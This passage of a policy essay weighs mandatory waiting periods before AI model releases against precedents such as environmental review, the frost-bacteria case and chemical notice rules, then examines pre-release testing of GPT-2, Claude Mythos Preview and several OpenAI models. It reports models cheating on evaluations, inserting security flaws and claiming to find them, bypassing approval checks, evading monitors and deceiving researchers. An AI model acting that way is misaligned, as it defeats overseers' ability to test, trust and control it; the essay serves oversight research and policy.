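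Exemptions can defeat the purpose of a waiting period. In one industry, the merger threshold exempted the deals that officials most needed to hear about. The arms law lets the seller decide that its own sale is too urgent for review. A notice rule for AI would need an exception for emergencies, such as when hospitals under attack need a new defensive model at once. Someone other than the developer should decide when to use the exception. It should allow a hosted release to the people who need the model, but releasing the weights should still require the full wait.

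## What environmental review shows about public objection

The public has a much larger formal role in American environmental review than in reviews of mergers or arms sales, where it has almost none. Agencies publish their plans and invite comments, and people whom a project would harm can ask a judge to stop it. Agencies have won most of these lawsuits, but even an unsuccessful suit can delay a project for years.

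### How the National Environmental Policy Act works

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) became law on January 1, 1970. It applies to what federal agencies build, fund or permit. It covers a private pipeline that needs a federal permit, but not a private company's release of an AI model, which doesn't need one.

Before a major action that would significantly affect the environment, the agency must write an environmental impact statement. If it isn't sure that the effects are significant, it can write a shorter environmental assessment first, and it can exempt whole classes of routine work. About 99% of decisions take one of these shorter routes. From the late 1970s until 2025, a full review had six steps:

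1. **Draft statement.** The agency announces the project, asks the public what it should study, and publishes a draft describing the likely effects and the alternatives.
2. **Comment period.** Anyone has at least 45 days to respond.
3. **Final statement.** The agency answers the comments and revises its analysis.
4. **Minimum wait.** The agency generally can't decide until 30 days after it publishes the final statement.
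5. **Decision.** The agency explains its choice in writing. It may approve the project even if the statement predicts serious damage.
6. **Lawsuit.** Opponents can ask a federal court to set the decision aside, usually within six years. They have to show that the agency studied the effects badly, not that the project is harmful.

Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies* explains that NEPA, unlike the Clean Air Act, contains no environmental restrictions of its own. But the version in the 2017 U.S. Code specifically required environmental impact statements to cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. Amendments in 2023 narrowed this to federal resources, so the clause no longer plainly covers a forest or fishery that the federal government doesn't own.

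NEPA requires an agency to identify what would be permanently lost if it acts, but the agency may still go ahead. It doesn't have to wait until it knows more or give the lost option any particular weight.

### How often people sue, and how often they win

Environmental reviews take far longer than the fixed waits they include. The White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which oversees NEPA, examined 1,276 impact statements from 2010 to 2018. The median review took 3.5 years and the average 4.5. The comment period and the final wait take up only two or three months of that. Agencies spend most of the rest studying the project and writing about it.

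Over one thirteen-year period, opponents challenged only about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court. That count includes many small decisions, so the rate for large, controversial projects is probably much higher. Opponents were less likely to challenge an impact statement in court when the agency had spent longer preparing it.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* examined 387 appeals-court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, and the suits generally added three to four years to a project, according to a summary in Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Report on NEPA litigation and the need for judicial reform*. Nonprofits such as the Sierra Club brought most of the cases.

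Those figures may not hold for NEPA suits in general. Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* argues that relying on appeals is a fatal weakness. An agency that loses at trial may fix its environmental impact statement instead of appealing, and a case that settles early never reaches an appeals court, so the cases that are appealed probably take longer than typical suits. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* later extended the study to more than 1,400 cases, including trial-court cases, but acknowledges that it isn't a complete catalogue. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) describes the new study as better, but argues that the study's sweeping recommendations ignore the limits of its data.

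More recent appeals look similar. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) counted 32 appeals decisions in 2025. Agencies won 22, lost three and had mixed results in six, which leaves one unclassified.

Agencies may win most suits because the suits are weak, or because they prepare careful reviews when they expect to be sued. In the second case, the right to sue does some good even when the suits fail. The statistics don't show which explanation is right. But if the 80% figure is roughly right and every suit held up its project, then for every project a court sent back, four would be delayed for nothing. In the test for whether a wait is worthwhile, the failed suits add to c, the cost of delay, but they add to s, the chance that a discovery changes what happens, only if the threat of a suit led somebody to improve the project.

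A lawsuit doesn't stop construction unless a court orders a halt. A developer may still wait, because lenders are reluctant to finance a project that a judge might stop. An AI developer would be less likely to wait, because publishing model weights takes minutes and needs no construction loan. A lawsuit would therefore protect nobody unless the court blocked the release before it happened.

### Shorter reviews and weaker lawsuits

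In 2023, Congress gave agencies two years to finish an impact statement and one year to finish an assessment. An agency can extend the deadline after consulting the applicant. If the agency misses the deadline, the applicant can ask a court to order it to finish, but the project isn't approved automatically. Since July 2025, an applicant can pay 125% of the review's expected cost to cut those deadlines roughly in half. A similar fee for AI reviews would help pay for testers, but it would also let the richest developers wait the shortest time.

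CEQ withdrew its central NEPA regulations in April 2025, after a court questioned whether CEQ ever had the power to issue them. Those regulations, not the Act, set the 45-day comment period and the 30-day wait. Each agency now sets its own procedures, and several have made public comment on a draft optional. The Act still requires agencies to ask for comments when they announce plans for a full statement, but that is before there is any analysis to read. An AI waiting period that existed only in an agency's regulations could disappear in the same way, so Congress would do better to write the number of days into the law.

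A month later, the Supreme Court made NEPA suits harder to win. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, and environmental groups and a Colorado county objected that it had neglected the effects of projects at either end of the line, such as oil drilling and refining. The Court ruled 8–0 for the Board, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Judges must give agencies substantial deference, and an agency needn't study the effects of projects that are separate in time and place. If a review is inadequate, the court doesn't always have to cancel the approval while the agency fixes the review, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which welcomes the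 ruling, says the Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger.

Copying the limit on separate projects into an AI rule would be a mistake. Much of the harm from a model would come from what other people did with it later, so a review that left out their actions would miss many of the main dangers.

Congress has also considered restricting who can sue. The SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025, would cut the time for filing a suit to 150 days and allow suits only from challengers who had raised their objection during a comment period. A short deadline makes sense for AI too, because a developer can't plan a release around a challenge that might arrive years later. The comment requirement is more debatable, and it would have ended the best-known case about releasing a new technology.

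### The frost bacteria

Some bacteria that live on leaves make a protein around which ice crystals form. In 1982, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed to spray crops with bacteria from which they had removed the gene for this protein. They hoped the altered bacteria would crowd out the natural ones and protect the plants from frost. Nobody had yet deliberately released a gene-spliced organism into the open environment.

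Reviewing the test in advance was attractive because bacteria multiply. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded this kind of research, had warned in the 1970s that if a dangerous organism spread, "subsequent cessation of experiments would not stop the diffusion of the hazardous agent". A congressional subcommittee described the risk as low in probability but high in consequence. Published model weights raise the same worry, although they spread only if people copy them.

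The university took NIH money, so it needed NIH's approval. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), NIH announced the proposal on September 22, 1982 and invited comments, but received none. Its expert committee voted 7–5 in favour, with two abstentions, after members had questioned the number of sites, the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall. The director postponed a decision. The scientists then cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee approved the new plan 19–0, and the director approved it on June 1, 1983. So the review had changed the experiment before any member of the public objected.

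Three months later, the Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued along with two other groups and two individuals, arguing that NIH had ignored NEPA. The scientists planned to start the test around May 25, 1984. On May 18, a federal judge stopped it and barred NIH from approving any other outdoor release.

On appeal, the university complained that the objectors had said nothing during the comment period. The appeals court usually refuses to hear an argument that nobody made to the agency first. It made an exception here because the first release of an engineered organism was so important, and because NIH itself had identified the danger that bacteria might spread. NIH had discussed that danger in only one sentence of the committee's minutes, and a reviewer had taken that sentence almost word for word from the scientists' own proposal. According to the sentence,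 insects or wind might carry some bacteria away, but few would survive. NIH didn't discuss what the survivors might do.

In February 1985, the appeals court kept the ban on the Berkeley test until NIH wrote an adequate assessment, but it lifted the ban on approving other releases. The objectors had won a better assessment of one experiment, though no judge had found that the bacteria were dangerous.

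### What the extra time revealed

Kimball (1985) noted in *Deliberate Release of Genetically Altered Frost Inhibiting Bacteria* that NIH's rules didn't bind private laboratories. By then, however, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had begun reviewing outdoor tests of microbes used as pesticides. Advanced Genetic Sciences, an Oakland company that wanted to spray similar bacteria on strawberries, notified EPA in November 1984. EPA replied in February that the company needed a permit and had to supply more data.

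EPA (1985) used the data to answer the question that NIH had skipped. It concluded that few of the altered bacteria would drift off the plot, that they would have no advantage over natural bacteria on the plants outside it, and that they didn't cause plant disease. EPA approved the test on November 14, 1985, with a 15-metre-wide strip of bare soil around the plot and monitoring for up to a year or more.

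The spraying didn't happen for another 17 months. The Foundation on Economic Trends sued again and lost in March 1986, when a judge upheld EPA's permit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). Monterey County, where the company had planned the test without consulting local officials, blocked the test. Then it emerged that the company had injected trees on its roof with the bacteria without permission. EPA fined the company $13,000 and suspended its permit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. The company's research director told Congress that staff hadn't considered this a field test because the trees could contain the bacteria, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Should Have Been Notified of Bacteria Test, Official Admits*. AI developers and regulators could similarly disagree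 about whether an agent running on company computers is contained.

EPA approved the strawberry test again in February 1987. On April 23, a state judge refused to stop it, finding "no credible evidence" that it could do harm. *Testing The Future* (Baskin, 1987) describes the next morning, when a scientist in a protective suit sprayed the plot near Brentwood, California, in front of dozens of reporters. Vandals had pulled up plants a few hours earlier.

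Lindow planted his potatoes near Tulelake five days later, on April 29, almost three years after the original date. The NEPA ruling caused only part of that delay. The university also postponed the test to reassure local residents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bacterium Test Delayed*. Further local opposition and lawsuits then ruled out a test in the fall of 1986, according to *Pending and Potential Planned Introductions of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, a 1988 appendix by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

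No problems appeared in the strawberry test, and treated plants survived temperatures several degrees colder than untreated plants could. A year later, both groups were working on further trials, and the press and the organizations that had sued gave the work little attention.

A harmless result doesn't prove that waiting was a mistake. If each release has a 5% chance of being dangerous, 19 out of 20 will be harmless whether or not anyone reviews them. A delay is better judged by what people learned during it. EPA's year of review produced evidence about spread, survival and plant disease that NIH hadn't asked for. The 17 months after EPA's first approval produced much less information about the bacteria and a great deal of conflict, some of it the company's own fault. A rule that allowed the year of review but required courts to settle any challenge quickly would have kept most of the benefit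 and avoided much of the later delay and conflict.

There were also reasons from the start to expect a low p, the chance of danger. The scientists had removed a gene without adding one, and comparable bacteria occur naturally. Baskin reports that the Oakland company was meanwhile selling natural ice-forming bacteria to ski resorts for making snow.

The delay also changed what other companies worked on. According to Baskin, some avoided gene splicing and altered microbes with chemicals or radiation, which was less precise but largely unregulated. Lindow and the Oakland company both tested such bacteria outdoors while litigation held up their gene-spliced versions. Another company, Mycogen, killed its engineered bacteria before spraying them so that they couldn't multiply. This made its product easier to control, whereas switching to radiation mostly avoided a rule. An AI rule could likewise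 lead some developers to host a model rather than publish its weights.

The Los Angeles Times reported that analysts disagreed about how much the controversy had hurt the industry. Some thought it had frightened investors away, while others blamed the stock market crash of October 1987. Some companies adapted. Crop Genetics International, for example, met federal officials before applying for a permit, invited government scientists to take part in its tests, and held town meetings. Its chief scientist called addressing public concern a cost of doing business. A credible threat of objection had led the company to seek criticism early, when changing its plans was still inexpensive.

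### New chemicals and the change of default in 2016

American chemical law allows a more direct comparison of what happens when a reviewer runs out of time, because Congress changed the default outcome but kept the notice period. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify EPA 90 days before it starts making a new chemical, and EPA can extend the review by up to 90 more days.

Before June 2016, a company could start production if the review period ended and EPA had not acted. The Act didn't require the company to test the chemical before giving notice, so EPA often had to estimate its dangers by comparing it with similar known chemicals. To restrict a chemical, officials had to make a case against it before the period ended. By 2005, EPA had taken some action to reduce the risks of about 3,500 (11%) of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted, according to the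 Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO also reported that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data.

An amendment in 2016 required EPA to reach a finding on every new chemical.

| | Until June 2016 | Since June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before production | 90 days | 90 days |
| EPA lacks the information to judge the chemical | EPA could order restrictions or testing, but didn't have to | EPA must issue an order restricting or prohibiting the chemical to the extent necessary |
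| EPA finds that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk | Production could start when the period ended | Production can start after the finding |
| EPA misses its deadline | Production could start | The company must keep waiting, though EPA generally has to refund its fee |

The change made restrictions much more common, because EPA could no longer let a chemical through by not acting. Congress had chosen the default, but officials still had to decide how much evidence was enough, so the size of the increase depended on who ran the agency. During the first Trump administration, EPA cleared some chemicals without an order if it had proposed a separate rule about their other possible uses. In 2021, it announced that it would stop doing this.

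The change also created a backlog of more than 600 notices by January 2017. The refund evidently wasn't enough to make EPA meet its deadline. In 2023, GAO reported that the agency was typically finishing fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days. In May 2025, EPA said that more than 504 new chemicals had been under review for longer than the law allowed.

The new default wasn't the only cause, since the 2016 amendment also gave EPA new duties to review older chemicals, and the agency was short of staff and modern computer systems. Before 2016, understaffing mostly led to chemicals entering production after a shallow review, but afterwards it made companies wait, even when their chemicals were safe. Some of the delayed chemicals were meant to replace older, more dangerous ones, which stayed in use in the meantime.

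This is the strongest evidence in these comparisons for Khan's worry about giving CAISI licensing power. The chemicals programme fell behind when its default changed, even though it had decades of experience and established methods, which CAISI would start without. But the old default let through many chemicals that EPA knew very little about, and some chemicals persist in water and soil long after production stops. Both points favour a single fixed extension when a regulator misses its deadline on a release of model weights.

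### The nonprofits' lawsuit of November 2026

People who want to object to an AI release have neither NEPA's comment period nor the public notice required for new chemicals. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

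Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which it says OpenAI discovered only days later. The complaint also quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of their own products, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

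Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. No court had ruled on the claims by November 13.

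The suit is much broader than the one against the Berkeley experiment. Rifkin's group knew what the scientists planned to release, where, and roughly when, and could point to an inadequate sentence in NIH's minutes. The AI plaintiffs had no such notice of the next model and no official review to criticise. They are asking a judge to halt the work of five companies based on past incidents and general warnings. In 1985, the appeals court was willing to stop a single experiment until somebody studied it properly, but it thought a ban on approving all the others went too far.

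A public notice rule could let future objectors ask for something smaller and more realistic. The developer would announce the kind of release, the date and a summary of the test results. Objectors would have perhaps ten days to argue that the developer or the reviewer had skipped a required test, and a court would have to decide before the waiting period ended. A judge can check whether a test was skipped more easily than whether a model might cause a catastrophe. Some test results would have to stay confidential, because a detailed account of how a model could help an attacker might be dangerous. Objectors would then know less than Rifkin's group did, and would depend on a regulator or independent evaluator who had seen the full results.

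## What testers and defenders did with the time before release

An independent evaluator can report only the problems it had time to find. In the test for whether a wait is worthwhile, d is the chance that outsiders discover a danger in time, and the starting case assumed that it was 0.6. Since 2019, AI developers have voluntarily held back several models for between a day and nine months. What testers and software companies did with that time gives a better idea of d. It also helps in estimating s, the chance that a discovery changes what happens, because finding a software flaw does little good until somebody repairs it.

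### GPT-2: nine months in four stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with spam. It had built four sizes of the model but at first published only the smallest, then released the others over the next nine months (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

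| 2019 | Number of weights | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help people and software learn to recognise them |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the model's social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and the code for a detector |

Between release stages, researchers at four institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 privately, after long negotiations over the legal terms. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people fake news stories that GPT-2 had written from the opening of a real New York Times article. People found the best stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, roughly the same as real articles.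 A second study, which didn't select the best stories, found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This helped OpenAI decide whether to release the largest version, because it would add fairly little to the 774-million version already published.

A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The altered models produced text consistent with each ideology, and an existing detector missed most of it. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, but it was less accurate on short passages.

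OpenAI also learned from the versions it had already released. Its staff watched public forums and found people discussing misuse but nobody building the tools for it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. Releasing a weaker version first is a good way to get the evidence from real use that is valuable in Gans's model, because the public was using that version while OpenAI still controlled the stronger one.

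However, other people could build the model in the meantime. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University each replicated GPT-2. The Munich student, Connor Leahy, decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. The Brown group did publish, partly to show that replication was possible. Solaiman and colleagues concede that secrecy was no longer workable, since OpenAI had described the method and released a small version. Each replica reduced L, the harm that further waiting could prevent.

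A leak can cut a staged release short. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which recounts the leak, estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. Some of the GPT-2 partners hadn't finished their work after nine months.

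### Mythos Preview: finding flaws and fixing them

Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from the public altogether. He thinks the fear about GPT-2 was reasonable at the time, although the model proved harmless. Anthropic had a much more specific reason for caution. In its tests, Mythos Preview could, without human help, find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them.

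On April 7, 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave the model to companies and organisations that could repair the software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. At that point, 99% of the serious flaws the model had found were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

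The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 they had found more than 10,000 that they or the model rated as high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

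Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Repairs to these projects were much slower. The May figures come from Anthropic's post and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's own dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
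|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Most possible flaws never reached a maintainer. Anthropic pays outside security firms to check whether possible flaws are real by reproducing them. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of them, but the model was finding possible flaws faster than they could check them. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers had gone through this check. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without it, so some of those may be false alarms. Maintainers were also struggling, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design repairs.

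In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, which is within the Warner bill's 21 days. That average presumably covers only flaws already fixed at the time, and so leaves out the slow ones. Even if all 629 patches in the November figures were for flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of that group after more than five months. The software industry's usual limit is 90 days, after which the person who found a flaw may publish it.

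These counts are rough. Anthropic probably misses some patches, because maintainers can repair a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November after staff found many duplicates. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public ledger behind an earlier version of the dashboard and found 202 fixed flaws where the dashboard gave 421. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, also found that Claude overstated their severity, rating 91.5% high or critical when maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3% of the same flaws. If maintainers are right, the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests. Garrity also found 18 flaws that were already patched when Anthropic reported them, so some of the work was redundant.

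Companies fix flaws faster when the code is their own. In three weeks, businesses used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to their not having to go through volunteers. But a patch protects only the people who install it. A browser can update itself overnight, while a fix for wolfSSL, a cryptography library in which Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates, has to reach billions of devices.

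The value of a wait depends more on the speed of repairs than on the speed of testing. Suppose that testers are certain to discover that a dangerous model can attack open-source software, so d is 1, but defenders patch only 12% of the flaws before release, and this prevents 12% of the harm. With the other figures from the starting case, the wait is worth $6 million, compared with $15 million when testers were less reliable but half of their discoveries changed the outcome. Maintainers can also fix the worst flaws first, and network operators can require a second proof of identity at login or disconnect old equipment. These network measures take days and don't depend on any particular patch.

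In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, many in power, water and health care. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. That gave defenders much longer than any waiting period in the bills before Congress, but most of the open-source flaws were still unpatched five months later. OpenAI took a similar approach in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability on the company's own scale. Businesses got the model first so they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

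### What a one-day review missed

Before Anthropic gave anyone outside the company access to Mythos Preview, it had to decide whether to let its own staff use the model widely. Earlier models had gone straight into the company's coding tools once they passed the tests run during training, but Mythos Preview's abilities worried Anthropic enough that it added a 24-hour review. According to Anthropic's system card, a small team ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel. They checked whether the model would evade safeguards, deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or steal its own weights. They also replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers.

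The reviewers found that the model sometimes invented steps it hadn't carried out, knowingly submitted incorrect proofs, and was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without alerting a monitor. But it refused to steal weights even under pressure, and they found no sign of consistent harmful goals. They recommended going ahead, and wide internal use began on February 24.

Anthropic acknowledges that the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only when staff were using the model under monitoring. For example, one early version started a second agent and wrote a script to press the approval key for it automatically. Another, asked to find security flaws, inserted some itself and reported them as if it had found them.

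These events were so rare that they would be difficult to find in a day. Early versions tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. At exactly that rate, a tester would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Clearly dishonest behaviour occurred in fewer than 1 in 500,000 responses, and at that rate the tester would need to read about 1.5 million. Testers can improve their odds by inventing situations that tempt a model to misbehave, but Anthropic found that its automated tester had trouble simulating the very long tasks in which the worst behaviour appeared. Because only a small group had access, the model was also used for fewer kinds of work than it was later.

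A longer review would have helped with some of this, but the 24 hours still gave worthwhile protection against blatant failures, and Anthropic plans to repeat the exercise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that Anthropic considers the final one greatly improved. The six weeks of monitored internal use before partners got the model therefore accomplished much that the one-day review couldn't.

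### How long outside testers had

Outside testers start later than a developer's own staff and see less. The nonprofit METR, which tests whether AI models could act dangerously on their own, has published some of the most detailed accounts of testing under these conditions. In April 2025, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in "a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It added that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough on its own to manage the risks.

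| OpenAI model | METR's time with it | What METR did not or could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | One week | Whether the model posed large-scale risks |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | "Relatively short" | How well they would do with better supporting software |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Four weeks | Whether its aims matched its developer's, or how people might misuse it |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks | Whether OpenAI's statements about its training were correct |
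| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not published | A reliable measure of its ability |

Two weeks of access can include much less than two weeks of useful testing. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025 and another on November 7. On November 11, it learned that the November 7 version was final. The next day, it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14. A law that counted 14 days from first access would have treated all this as a full review. It would be better to start the count when reviewers have a working final version, and restart it if the developer changes the model substantially.

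METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions, such as whether training had given the model a reason to hide its reasoning. METR could not check these answers. The answers to the most important questions arrived five days after METR sent the list, so waiting for them took up part of the period even though OpenAI was cooperative.

METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was then limiting to a few companies at the government's request. METR could read the model's unedited reasoning and test a version without the usual safeguards. It tried to measure the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated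 time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range of 13 to 11,400) if it ignored those attempts.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model couldn't fully automate AI research partly on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. More days might not have solved this problem, because METR needed harder tasks and a better way to stop the cheating.

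Some evidence becomes available only after release. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR found that another part of Anthropic's February risk report, on automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. A reviewer with a 30-day limit might have raised these doubts but probably couldn't have settled them.

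The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also examined Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Dangers of this kind are much easier to establish before release.

Outside testers may also find dangers that they aren't free to report. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI didn't use this right to change any conclusion, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't fear losing it after publishing unflattering results. A notice law could do much the same by giving reviewers the right to get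 access and publish their results.

### Can AI speed up the testing?

AI already does much of the searching. Anthropic used an earlier Claude model to summarise several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's behaviour in training and flag anything surprising. Anthropic's standard automated audit runs 2,300 sessions in which one model probes another and a third scores the results. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped the group's testers judge that the model was unlikely to be hiding its abilities.

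People still have to check what AI monitors flag. In METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and staff confirmed only 14. A similar monitor flagged seven attempts as possible deliberate underperformance, and all seven were false alarms. METR had previously found that this monitor caught 79% of artificial examples, so it could also have missed a real one.

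Models are getting harder to test. A model that can work alone for 11 hours needs to be tested on tasks at least that long, and METR has very few of them. In November 2025, METR estimated that its tasks could measure time horizons of up to about 10 hours. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol had passed that limit even on the strictest count. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. AI tools have clearly shortened the search for software flaws, where a tester can confirm a finding by running the attack. There is much less evidence that these tools have shortened the time it takes to decide whether a model is trustworthy.

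Nobody has measured d directly, so the values below are rough judgements for an outside review of about four weeks with good access. The last column uses the other figures from the starting case.

| Kind of danger | d | Most that the delay may cost |
|---|---|---|
| An ability that testers can try out, such as attacking software | 0.8 | $20 million |
| Rare misbehaviour during long tasks | 0.2 | $5 million |
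| Harm that appears only when millions of people use the model | 0.05 | $1.25 million |

A single value of 0.6 is therefore too low for some dangers and much too high for others. Doubling the wait would probably do little about the dangers for which it is too low. It might do more about rare misbehaviour, but only if reviewers spent the extra weeks watching the model do real work.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopped from the inside

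OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of testing that stopped a release, though it didn't involve a waiting period. The company planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, and expected it to handle more complex work with less human help. OpenAI researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had tried to deceive the researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the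 Bar'*).

Insiders found the problem and decided what to do about it. This is good evidence that a developer sometimes gives up a release without being forced to, so *a*, the chance of an adequate voluntary response, is well above zero for some dangers. It also slightly weakens the case for a mandatory wait, because outsiders add nothing to *d* when they find only what the developer's staff would have found and acted on anyway.

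But OpenAI had commercial reasons to shelve this model. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI still had a new model to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. A company would find it much harder to shelve a model that satisfied customers but endangered strangers, such as one skilled at designing weapons. The public is also more likely to hear about a model that a company shelved than about one that executives released when researchers wanted to shelve it.

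Outsiders could check for such cases if they had the information insiders had. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes to examine developers' records of internal incidents and whether training might be hiding worse behaviour. It would also study whether a company's own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing. After reviewing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concluded that a traditional pre-release test can't show whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A reviewer who already had such access could spend a 30-day wait examining the new model's particular risks, and would know whether the developer's staff had objected to releasing it.

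## What happened when governments reviewed models before release

METR must negotiate with each developer for access to models and records. Governments have more leverage, and in 2026 the American government began to use it. Its reviews are the most direct evidence on s, which in the test for waiting is the chance that a discovery changes what happens. Officials altered two releases in June 2026, and both cases are fairly well documented because the companies complained in public. The public knows much less about what has happened since August, when the White House finished its rules for these reviews and decided not to publish them.

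### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

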